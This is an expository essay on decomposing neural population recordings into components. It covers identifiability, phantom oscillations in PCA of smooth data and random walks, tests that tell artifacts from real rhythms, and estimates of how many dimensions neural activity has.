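# Decomposing brain activity into components: which findings held up, and what follows for interpreting neural networks

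## What a decomposition does, and what it means for a component to be real

Neuroscientists who record many neurons at once usually simplify the recording before they interpret it. A decomposition does this mathematically by rewriting the recording as a sum of a few patterns across the neurons, called components. Each component has a strength that varies over time. Researchers have used components to describe how animals hold a stimulus in memory, reach a decision or prepare a movement, and they now apply closely related methods to artificial neural networks. But electrodes don't measure components directly. A component depends on both the recording and the method, so researchers need further evidence to show how much of it reflects the brain rather than the method.

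### From single neurons to a table of numbers

Classical neurophysiology studied one neuron at a time. An experimenter placed an electrode near a cell, varied a stimulus or a movement, and plotted the cell's firing rate (spikes per second) against that variable. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, a review of population methods, write that the resulting tuning curve is still among the most direct descriptions of many sensory areas. Tuning curves are less useful in areas that support memory and decisions. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, described neurons in the prefrontal cortex with mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Such a neuron's tuning curve for one variable can change with the value of another, and can change again later in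 the same trial. A hundred of these neurons would have a hundred different tuning curves, with no obvious way to summarize them.

Recording technology added to the difficulty. Electrode arrays now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and imaging can record tens of thousands in the brain of a young zebrafish. With that much data, researchers naturally turned to studying population activity, meaning the firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment.

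To get from raw voltages to population activity, software detects spikes in the voltage trace, assigns each one to a putative neuron by the shape of its waveform, and smooths each neuron's spikes into a firing rate. Researchers then commonly average the rate over repeated trials of the same condition, such as reaches to one particular target. This averaging removes whatever differed from one trial to the next. The result is a three-way table, or tensor, of neurons by times by conditions. A recording of 100 neurons at 50 time points during reaches to 8 targets fills a table of 40,000 numbers.

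Most methods need a two-way table, so the analyst lays the conditions end to end. The example becomes a matrix with 100 rows, one per neuron, and 400 columns, one for each time in each condition. Each column is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and over a trial the point traces a path, or trajectory. Flattening the table is a choice, and it can hide whether the data can be rebuilt from fewer patterns across neurons or across conditions. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compared the two. All the recordings from primary visual cortex were simpler across neurons, and all those from primary motor cortex were simpler across conditions. This difference was not apparent from the surface features of the responses.

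### Patterns, strengths and a remainder

Nearly every linear method in this field starts from the same equation:

X = AS + E

X is the flattened table, with N neurons and M columns. A has N rows and d columns, and each column is one pattern, which lists how much each neuron takes part. S has d rows and M columns and holds the strength of each pattern at each moment. E is the part of the recording that the patterns do not reproduce. The number of components, d, is usually far smaller than N. With d = 5, the 40,000 numbers in the example shrink to 500 for the patterns and 2,000 for the strengths.

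The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the data's variation that the components reproduce. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that, across many brain areas and tasks, most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons can be captured with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. It also explains that researchers call the strengths in S latent variables because these are inferred, never observed.

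Suppose there are three neurons and two patterns. The first pattern is (2, 1, 0), which drives neuron 1 strongly, neuron 2 weakly and neuron 3 not at all. The second is (0, 1, 2). If their strengths at some moment are 3 and 1, the three neurons fire at 6, 4 and 2. Neuron 2 always fires at the average of the other two, whatever the strengths, so all the points fall on a flat plane inside the three-dimensional space. If neuron 2 had fired at 5 instead of 4, no combination of the two patterns would match the rates exactly, and the mismatch would go into E.

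Researchers call a plane of this kind a subspace. Many also use "neural manifold" for the restricted surface, flat or curved, where they find population activity. Bayones and colleagues would reserve "manifold" for a structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a curvature or topology that a linear method would miss, and demonstrably constrains what the population can do.

### One recording, many solutions

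The same three neurons have another description that fits just as well. Take the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) instead:

| Moment | Rates of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Strengths of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | Strengths of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 and 4 | 5 and −3 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |

Both descriptions reproduce every rate exactly, but they suggest different biology. In the first, two separate inputs drive two overlapping groups of cells. In the second, the whole population shares one overall level of activity, and a second signal pushes neurons 1 and 3 in opposite directions.

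The same ambiguity arises in general. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) shows that if A and S fit the data, then so do AB and B⁻¹S for any invertible matrix B, because B and B⁻¹ cancel. The product is unchanged, so the remainder and the explained variance are too. High explained variance is therefore evidence that the subspace captures the data, but not evidence for any particular set of axes within it. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) similarly note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that reducing the number of dimensions need not suffer from this ambiguity if the aim is only to find the right subspace.

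To return a single answer, a method has to add a criterion to the equation. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Independent component analysis looks for strengths that are statistically independent of one another. Sparse coding allows only a few patterns to be active at any moment. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to language models, rebuilding a model's internal activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Demixed PCA uses the task's labels to look for components that each follow one variable, such as the stimulus or the decision. Methods that fit latent dynamics require the strengths at each moment to follow from those at the previous moment by a fairly simple rule.

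In the three-neuron case, these choices limit which patterns a method can return. PCA could never return both (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), because they are not at right angles. A method that forbids negative numbers, as some do, could never return (1, 0, −1).

Sometimes the added criterion is openly a convention. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on predicting one set of neural activity from another, resolves the same ambiguity in its weight matrix by requiring perpendicular columns sorted by size, which leaves only the signs open. The analyst then gets the same answer on every run because of this rule, not because of anything in the brain. Bayones and colleagues make the related point that PCA components are perpendicular by construction, so finding them perpendicular is not evidence about how a circuit separates its signals. Nearly perpendicular subspaces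 are informative if the method did not require them and they appear again in separate halves of the data.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, extend this point to all such methods. Each method searches for projections of the data that are special in some respect, and any result it returns is compatible with many possible realities.

### Components as summaries

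For some purposes this does not matter. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes two attitudes that often go unstated. On the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool. It condenses thousands of activity traces into a handful, removes fluctuations specific to single cells, and lets a researcher ask what the population encodes or which neurons behave alike. Using it this way does not require assuming that the brain itself operates with so few variables. A short description may work partly because an experiment observes only a short stretch of an animal's life, often in one task.

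This position is reasonable, and much useful work needs nothing stronger. A component that helps to decode an intended movement is useful even if another set of axes would have worked equally well. On this view, a summary should be judged by how much of the activity it keeps and whether it helps with the next recording.

Even when used only as a summary, a decomposition can omit important activity. Humphries points out that the discarded fluctuations, which the observer treats as noise, may not be noise to the brain. Some neurons fire largely independently of their neighbours and so contribute almost nothing to shared patterns. Modelling work suggests that in visual cortex, these may be the cells that respond most consistently to a stimulus.

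The strong principle is a theory about the brain. According to this theory, the circuit really is a system of a few variables, which many neurons implement together because single neurons are fragile and spikes are a coarse way to transmit a continuous signal. In its most extreme form, the strong principle implies that a neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left has no tuning to left turns of its own and merely contributes heavily to the population trajectory that means "left". Humphries suspects that both principles hold in the brain to some degree. Researchers can interpret the same plot either way, so it helps to be exact about what we claim when we call a component real.

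### Four claims in one word

Calling a component real can mean that it recurs in new data. Analysts test this by fitting the components on one part of the recording and looking for them in another part, in later sessions, in other neurons or in other animals. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* tested whether the patterns found in a small sample of neurons hold for a larger one. The study used recordings from monkey visual cortex and simulated networks, and applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates variability shared across neurons from variability private to each neuron. Tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns that generalised to larger portions of the network. Replication rules out accidents of sampling, but it is weak evidence for anything more, because a method biased towards a certain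 shape will have the same bias in the next recording.

A stronger claim is that the component is more than a by-product of simpler properties of the data. Firing rates change smoothly, neurons correlate with their neighbours, and similar conditions evoke similar responses. These properties alone may produce an impressive pattern when researchers search a large table of data. Researchers can test for this with surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep chosen simple properties of the recording but otherwise lack the structure in question. One easy method is to shift each neuron's trace by its own random amount of time, which preserves its mean rate and most of its smoothness but destroys its coordination with the other cells.

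Elsayed and Cunningham's more demanding method for making surrogate data matches the means and the correlations across time, neurons and conditions all at once. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, a study of people with paralysis, explains the logic. The researchers run the same analysis on the real recording and on many surrogates, and the pattern should be stronger in the real recording if the population has structure beyond those simple features. The result depends on which properties the surrogates keep. If the pattern is no stronger in the real recording, it is still present in the data, but those properties are enough to explain it.

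The third claim is that the components are unique, meaning that no other set would account for the data equally well. The technical term is identifiability. Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable when two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of observations. They illustrate a failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve and reports heads if the number is positive. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation affects the tosses, so more tosses could not show which curve the computer used.

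For components, researchers accept a slightly looser standard and ignore differences of order and scale, since doubling a pattern while halving its strength changes nothing of interest. Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the algorithm that fits it, so getting the same components on every run does not show that they are the only ones possible. A proof of identifiability also assumes that the data arose in the way the model describes, a condition that *Convex Efficient Coding* states explicitly. If the data arose differently, the components can be wrong even though the theorem is correct.

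The most ambitious claim is that the system uses the component, meaning that later activity or behaviour depends on it. Recordings alone rarely settle this, because different mechanisms can generate identical observations. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with three models of decision-making that can produce trajectories that look the same. One relaxes towards a resting point while its input drives it, another accumulates evidence perfectly, and the third settles into one of two stable states.

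Perturbation means changing the activity directly, for instance with a small electric current or with light, and checking whether the predicted effect follows. When an experimenter fixes a variable, its value no longer depends on its own past, and models that made the same predictions for the undisturbed recording may now make different ones. Perturbation can therefore provide evidence about uniqueness as well as use. The classical experiment, silencing a whole region and measuring what the animal can no longer do, shows that the region is involved in the behavior but not which pattern of activity within it matters. To test a particular pattern, the experimenter would have to push activity along that pattern, push it equally hard in another direction, and compare the results.

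A network can also use activity that has no unique decomposition into components. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), a theoretical study of circuits that compute with a few latent variables, shows that any invertible matrix can remix those variables without changing the neural dynamics or the behavioural output. In the three-neuron example, if neuron 1 excites a downstream cell and neuron 3 inhibits it to the same degree, the cell's input is the difference between their rates. That difference is twice the strength of (1, 0, −1) in one description and twice the difference between the two strengths in the other. The cell depends on activity in the plane, and its response is the same whichever axes the analyst chooses.

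## Principal component analysis and the waves it finds in smooth data

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance one after another, is often the first method researchers try on a large recording. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on EEG and MEG, which measure brain activity from outside the head, uses PCA to plot the path of activity across all the sensors while people make or imagine a movement. If the data change smoothly, such paths tend to curve and loop, and the strengths of the components tend to look like waves, even when nothing in the brain is oscillating.

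### From the recording to the components

The calculation starts from the table X, with one row per neuron and one column per moment. The analyst first centres the data by subtracting each neuron's average rate from its row, and then forms the covariance matrix:

C = XXᵀ/M

Here M is the number of columns. C has a row and a column for every neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show how strongly two neurons rise and fall together. The components are the eigenvectors of C, meaning the patterns a that satisfy

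Ca = λa

Multiplying such a pattern by C scales it without changing its direction. The scaling factor, λ, is the pattern's eigenvalue and equals the variance of the data along it. The analyst sorts the patterns by eigenvalue and keeps the largest few. Projecting the centred data onto a pattern gives the pattern's strength at each moment. The explained variance is the sum of the kept eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

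If two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The first component, in which the two cells rise and fall together, explains 90 per cent of the variance.

Now suppose that the second neuron's swings are three times as large and nothing else changes. Its variance is 45 and the covariance is 12. The correlation between the cells is still 0.8, but the first component now weights the second neuron 3.6 times as heavily as the first and explains 97 per cent of the variance instead of 90. Dividing each neuron's trace by its standard deviation restores the weights (1, 1) and the 90 per cent. However, a nearly silent cell, whose trace is mostly noise, then counts as much as a busy one.

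Choices the analyst makes before computing the matrix also affect the components. Without centring, the first component tends to point towards the average firing rates, which are usually of little interest. Smoothing the spikes removes fast fluctuations, so a few slow components explain a larger share of the remaining variance. Averaging over trials has a similar effect, and it also blurs any event whose timing varies between trials. An explained variance of 90 per cent therefore means little without a description of how the analyst prepared the data.

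### Why smoothness produces waves

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that data with no oscillations can have oscillating principal components. Smoothness in the data is enough to cause this, and so are shifts in time or space. Almost all brain recordings have at least one of these properties.

PCA can produce waves even though it ignores the order of the moments. Shuffling the columns of X would leave the patterns and their eigenvalues unchanged. The waves can be explained using a second covariance matrix, XᵀX, which compares moments instead of neurons. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XXᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the time courses of the components. (If a is an eigenvector of XXᵀ, then multiplying Xᵀa by XᵀX returns Xᵀa times the same eigenvalue.) The shape of the time courses therefore depends only on how similar the population activity is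 at each pair of moments.

Suppose this similarity depends only on the lag, the time between the two moments. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a short explanation of the effect, gives the intuition: if activity moves in roughly even steps, moments 1 and 2 should resemble each other about as much as moments 2 and 3 do. Write c(u) for the covariance at lag u. Multiplying the matrix by a wave, cos(ωt), adds up copies of the wave shifted forwards and backwards, each weighted by c(u). The copies come in pairs, and each pair simplifies:

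cos(ω(t + u)) + cos(ω(t − u)) = 2 cos(ωu) cos(ωt)

Every pair is just the original wave times a number. The whole sum is therefore the original wave times

c(0) + 2c(1)cos(ω) + 2c(2)cos(2ω) + …

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with that sum as its eigenvalue. The same argument works for sines. The result is only approximate for a recording of finite length, because some of the shifted copies extend past its edges near the start and end. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) likewise states that the link between principal components and sinusoids holds rigorously only in the limit.

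The eigenvalue also determines which waves come first. If every neuron's trace is pure noise, with no relation between one moment and the next, c(0) is the only nonzero covariance and every wave has the same eigenvalue, say 1. Suppose the analyst then smooths the traces by averaging each value with the one before it, and rescales them to their original variance. Neighbouring moments now have a covariance of 0.5, and the eigenvalue becomes 1 + cos(ω). A wave that repeats every 20 moments has an eigenvalue of 1.95, one that repeats every 4 moments has an eigenvalue of 1, and one that flips at every moment has an eigenvalue of 0. PCA will return the slow waves first only because the analyst smoothed the noise.

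The same argument applies beyond time, to any quantity for which the similarity between two values depends only on how far apart they are. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives that for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere, the components correspond to waves across the grid.

### Waves from small shifts

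Suppose every neuron's rate rises and falls once in a single hump, f(t), but some neurons peak a little earlier than others. Moving the hump earlier by a small time τ gives approximately f(t) + τf′(t), where f′ is the slope of the hump. Each neuron's activity is therefore approximately a mix of two time courses, the hump and its slope. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add the slope of the slope, which has one more swing.

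*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives this explanation for derivative-shaped components in neurons pooled from separate sessions. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) found something similar. One version of its analysis averaged the data before PCA. Over a three-second window, the first two components showed a ramp and a decline, which another version also found, but the third and fourth looked like sinusoids. The author attributed the sinusoids to small offsets in timing and used the other version.

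When copies of a signal are shifted by large amounts, PCA can lose the signal's original shape. Konstantin (2012) made a 250-point signal from 50 random levels, like an irregular staircase, then made 1,000 copies, each shifted sideways by a random amount and wrapped round at the ends. PCA on the copies returned smooth sines and cosines at the frequencies that were strongest in the staircase's Fourier transform, with no sign that all the copies had the same stepped shape.

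### The random walk, with numbers

A random walk is the clearest example, because it has no rhythm and its components can be calculated. For example, the firing rates of 1,000 neurons could each move up or down by a random amount at each of 100 moments, independently of one another. The covariance of a random walk depends on time as well as lag, because the walk spreads out, so it needs its own derivation. Moore and Ahmed (2017) give one in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*.

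With many more neurons than moments, the population's steps at different moments are almost perpendicular to each other, and the randomness nearly disappears from the moment-by-moment covariance matrix. After centring, the inverse of this matrix has a simple form. (Strictly it is a pseudo-inverse, because centring sets one eigenvalue to zero.) Away from the ends, it replaces each value xₜ with 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₊₁. Applied to a wave cos(θt), this gives back the same wave multiplied by 2 − 2cos(θ). The ends allow only waves that fit a whole number of half-cycles into the recording, which means θ = πk/m, where m is the number of moments and k is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are therefore

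λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/m)) ≈ m² / (π²k²)

The eigenvalues add up to (m² − 1)/6. Dividing each eigenvalue by this total gives component k's share of the variance, which is close to 6/(π²k²) for a long walk. With m = 100 moments, the first three eigenvalues are about 1,013, 253 and 113, out of a total of 1,666.5.

| Component | Cycles across the recording | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
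| 1 | ½ | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | 1½ | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 87% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.4% | 95% |

Each neuron's activity drifted independently, but a researcher who relied on explained variance would conclude that three shared signals account for most of the activity of the 1,000 neurons.

Plots of these components are misleading too. The second wave completes two half-cycles while the first completes one, and since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic curve. A plot of one wave against another is called a Lissajous curve. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got curves that matched the formula closely. They also applied the result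 to the path of a network's weights during training. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, not just a bell curve, as long as it has many more independent directions than the walk has steps.

Real recordings rarely have ten times as many neurons as moments, but the first component's share of the variance does not depend much on that ratio. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, the average share stayed near 61 per cent regardless of the walk's length or number of dimensions, although individual low-dimensional walks varied more.

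A more serious difference is that firing rates do not drift for ever. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this by adding a pull back towards the average at each step. The components are still approximately waves, but the eigenvalues of the slowest ones level off instead of following 1/k². So a recording that contains only smooth noise can still depart from the 61, 15 and 7 per cent pattern.

### Images and genes

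Researchers in other fields had found these waves long before 2023, and they did not always treat them as a problem. In *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves*, Baddeley and Hancock (1991) used a neural network to extract principal components from photographs. The first component was a Gaussian blob, followed by horizontal and vertical patterns shaped like its first derivative and then its higher derivatives. Two of the components responded to bars, and were about as selective for orientation as experiments on human vision had estimated. In *The principal components of natural images*, Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992) compared such patterns with those in visual cortex.

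The derivation above offers a simpler explanation of the patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and the similarity depends mostly on how far apart they are, so PCA should return wave-like patterns. Dyer and Kording read the 1992 result this way, but they also count it among the oldest insights into why neurons might encode images as they do. Both readings can be right, because the components reflect the statistics of photographs and a visual system could have adapted to those statistics. But the resemblance between the components and cortical cells is weak evidence for how the cells came to be that way, because almost any set of smooth images would give similar components.

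In human genetics, researchers did draw an unsafe, and possibly mistaken, inference from the waves. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had mapped the principal components of genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient population expansions. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can arise without any expansion if people mate mostly with others who live nearby, so that genetic similarity falls with distance, which geneticists call isolation by distance. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) describe the resulting periodic shapes as confounding the signatures of specific migrations, and offer a version of PCA that models the local similarity separately.

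Novembre and Stephens showed that the gradients could not establish that the expansions had happened, though they may have. Later simulations made the original interpretation even harder to defend. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, François and colleagues simulated farmers spreading across Europe and mixing to varying degrees with resident hunter-gatherers. The main gradient often ran perpendicular to the spread, so even where an expansion had occurred, someone who took the gradient as its direction could have been wrong by 90 degrees.

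### Would a more flexible method help?

In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording attribute the problem partly to PCA's restrictions. They illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components. The first is a single Gaussian cloud, which PCA describes fully. The second consists of several clouds, and PCA cannot match their directions because its components must be perpendicular. In the third, the points trace the outline of a dinosaur. A method that can fit curves would recover the outline as a single bent line, while PCA returns two perpendicular axes unrelated to its shape.

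One response is to use a method whose assumptions are closer to how the data arose. Dyer and Kording think this can make the results easier to interpret, even though the model is more complicated. But they warn that flexible methods can also produce structure that isn't in the data. Their examples include jPCA, which looks for rotations and can return them when there are none, and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to place some pairs of examples close together and others far apart, so the result depends on which pairs the analyst counts as alike.

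Their warning seems right, and in one respect the problem is worse for flexible methods than for PCA. A page of algebra predicts what PCA will return from smooth noise, but most flexible methods have no such formula, so the only way to learn what they return from structureless data is to run them on some.

Dyer and Kording also raise the more radical possibility of no longer looking for a simple explanation and instead training very large models to predict brain activity and behaviour. They concede that prediction is much easier than interpretation. Such a model could decode movements very well without showing whether a particular wave is a rhythm in the brain.

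### Telling a phantom wave from a real rhythm

The first warning sign of phantom oscillations is in the components themselves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), drawing on Shinn, describes the typical pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower ones explain more variance. A real rhythm more often produces a pair of components at one frequency, because it takes both a sine and a cosine to describe neurons that are active at different points of the cycle. This is only a rough guide, since Konstantin's shifted staircases also produced sines and cosines.

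A better test is to change the length of the recording window. The periods of a random walk's phantom waves are proportional to the window's length. In a one-second window, the first three have periods of 2, 1 and 0.67 seconds. In a half-second window, they have periods of 1, 0.5 and 0.33 seconds. A real rhythm at 10 cycles per second has a period of 0.1 seconds in both. It should also be visible without PCA, as a peak in the power spectra of individual neurons or single trials, whereas a random walk's spectrum falls steadily as frequency rises. Waves that come from shifts need a different check, because their width depends on the underlying hump and not on the window. For these, the analyst can align the responses by their peaks and see whether the wave shrinks.

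Shinn found that the usual forms of cross-validation do not detect phantom oscillations. If the analyst fits the components on half of the neurons and tests them on the other half, the same slow waves will fit both halves because both are smooth. Moore and Ahmed found a similar problem in influenza research. Earlier work had placed strains of the virus on a two-dimensional map according to how well antibodies against one strain blocked another, and the map predicted held-out measurements well. Moore and Ahmed generated artificial measurements from a random walk in 100 dimensions and applied the same procedure. Adding dimensions beyond two did not improve the held-out predictions for the artificial data either.

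Holding out a stretch of time does work for a random walk. Moore and Ahmed ran PCA on the first half of a walk and measured how much variance the same patterns captured in the second half. The first component's dominance largely disappeared, because the direction a walk drifts early on doesn't predict where it goes next. When they gave 14 of the 100 dimensions steps ten times as large as the rest, this test recovered the 14. Applied to neurons, the test checks whether the activity of the same cells keeps changing together, which smoothness alone would not cause.

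Economists have a related remedy for data that drift. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) show that such data can make a few factors appear to explain most of the movement. They advise always comparing an analysis of the raw levels with one of the changes from one moment to the next. For a random walk, the changes are independent steps, so the dominant components vanish. In neural data, however, taking differences suppresses slow signals and magnifies fast noise, so a slow component that fades after differencing may have been real but weak.

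Surrogate data can help if they match the question. For time series, *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for analysing ring- and doughnut-shaped activity, creates surrogates by copying the recording and randomly shifting the traces in time. If the real recording concentrates no more variance in its first components than the shifted copies do, the comparison gives no evidence of coordination. The number of copies limits how strong the evidence can be. With 50 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. More importantly, if every neuron really does oscillate, the shifted copies will oscillate too, so this comparison cannot show whether a wave is a phantom.

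A test for a rhythm needs surrogates that are as smooth as the recording but have no rhythm. Climate scientists have faced the same problem when looking for cycles in slowly drifting temperatures. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith compare the variance of each component with its variance in many simulated runs of coloured noise, meaning random fluctuations in which slow changes are stronger than fast ones. To count as a rhythm, a component must have more variance at its frequency than the noise would produce there.

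Even a wave that passes this test may not come from neurons. In EEG, eye movements and muscle activity can dominate a component, and *From Signals to Trajectories* recommends checking how heavily each sensor contributes before interpreting the path. A component that separates two kinds of movement might reflect activity in the motor cortex or people moving their eyes differently in the two conditions.

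## How many dimensions neural activity has

Every decomposition needs a number of components, which the equation X = AS + E does not specify. Humphries notes that the right number depends on the population. A few components are enough if most neurons take part in a few common sequences of activity, but many are needed if the neurons have little in common. Analysts rarely know this beforehand, so they often add components until the explained variance passes a threshold such as 80 or 90 per cent.

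Estimates of the number of dimensions have tended to be small. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, surveyed 20 experiments on macaques, rodents and insects. A dozen components or fewer captured a large share of the variance, even in recordings of several hundred neurons. Some neuroscientists took such results as evidence that the brain's wiring is specially organised to produce simple activity, but an easy task, a short recording or the analyst's method of counting can also keep the number small.

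### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is a count that needs no threshold. It uses the eigenvalues λ from PCA, which are the variances along the components:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

D is 4 if four components have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one component has nearly all the variance. Two components with variances 9 and 1 give a D of 100/82, or about 1.22.

A random walk shows how far D can be from the number of directions that the activity visits. In a long walk through very many dimensions, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k². The sum of 1/k² is π²/6 and the sum of 1/k⁴ is π⁴/90, so

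D = (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 90/36 = 2.5

Nearly every step of the walk goes in a new direction, so 1,000 steps occupy about 1,000 dimensions. But the participation ratio is 2.5, and capturing 99 per cent of the variance takes about 60 components. All three numbers are correct, and they differ because the eigenvalues shrink gradually, with no natural cut-off. For such cases, *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) interprets the participation ratio as the scale over which the eigenvalues decay.

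A single number also doesn't show how variance falls off across components. Variances of 4, 4 and 1 have the same participation ratio as variances of 5, 2 and 2, about 2.45, although only the second set has a dominant component.

### Simple tasks allow few dimensions

Gao and colleagues calculated the maximum number of dimensions an experiment could reveal. They used recordings from two monkeys reaching to eight targets, with reaches lasting about 600 milliseconds. Population activity cannot change direction instantly. In monkey H, it stayed similar to itself for a correlation time τ of 126 milliseconds, so its path could enter a new dimension only about once in that time. For a single reach of duration T, the theory gives a maximum of √(2/π) × T/τ, or 3.8 dimensions.

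The same argument applies to the direction of the reach. Activity in monkey H changed appreciably only when the direction changed by about Δ = 1.82 radians, and a full circle is 2π radians. At any one moment, then, a circle of targets allows at most √(2/π) × 2π/Δ, or 2.8 dimensions. Multiplying the two limits gives what Gao and colleagues call the neural task complexity (NTC):

NTC = 4T / (τΔ)

They proved that the participation ratio cannot exceed this number or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

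| Monkey | Recorded units | Neural task complexity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

In both animals, the participation ratio is far below the number of neurons and much closer to the limit set by the task. When Gao and colleagues analysed single reaches, or all directions at a single moment, discarding up to two-thirds of monkey H's neurons barely changed the result. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise monkey H's participation ratio above 10.5.

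Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity was as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allowed. That is a generous reading for monkey G, whose 4.6 dimensions are only just over half the NTC. But their main point holds. A dimension count far below the number of neurons is evidence of a special circuit only if it is also far below the NTC, because a random smooth surface with no other structure would reach the NTC. Some circuits would stay well below it, such as a fast network that amplifies a few directions of activity and damps the rest.

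The limit is calculated for a given smoothness of activity, but the circuit may produce some of that smoothness. The analyst may also add to it, since smoothing the spikes more heavily lengthens τ, and doubling τ halves the limit.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had already concluded that richer data require harder tasks, not just more neurons. Results from sensory areas fit this. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports that dimensionality changed systematically with the complexity of the stimulus. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded from the taste cortex of rats and found that dimensionality rose in proportion to the number of neurons, more steeply between trials than during a stimulus.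 The theory predicts this steady rise when the number of neurons is the tighter limit.

### Recordings of thousands to a million neurons

Natural images vary in many more ways than reaches to eight targets. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues showed awake mice 2,800 natural images, each twice, while imaging about 10,000 neurons. Neurons respond a little differently each time the same image appears, and ordinary PCA would count this noise as extra dimensions. The researchers therefore found the components from the first showing and measured how closely each component's strengths matched between the two showings. Noise that differs between showings cancels on average, which leaves the variance due to the images.

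The variance of the nth component fell as 1/n, much more slowly than in a random walk. The statistics of natural images follow a similar pattern, but the 1/n decay in the neural responses persisted after the researchers removed that pattern from the images. They also proved that if the variance fell much more slowly than 1/n, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response.

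Even so, one could call this activity fairly low-dimensional. An exact 1/n decay over 2,800 components has a participation ratio of only 44, although reaching 80 per cent of the variance takes about 510 components. The decay estimate is also open to dispute. Pospisil and Pillow developed methods for recordings with more neurons than trials, and their paper *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* found that the variance of later components falls off faster than 1/n. If so, the weakest dimensions hold less signal than the original analysis implied. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) found high-dimensional structure in human visual cortex that conventional methods miss, contrary to theories that the later stages of visual cortex compress images into a few dimensions.

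In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues report the largest recordings, of one million neurons across the mouse cortex. They had no repeated stimulus to separate signal from noise, so they used shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which divides the neurons into two groups and finds pairs of patterns, one in each group, whose strengths rise and fall together. It then checks whether each pair still varies together at moments left out of the fit. Noise confined to single neurons should fail this check. The group's software, *scaling_analysis*, repeats the analysis for samples of different sizes and tests how well the animal's behaviour predicts the components.

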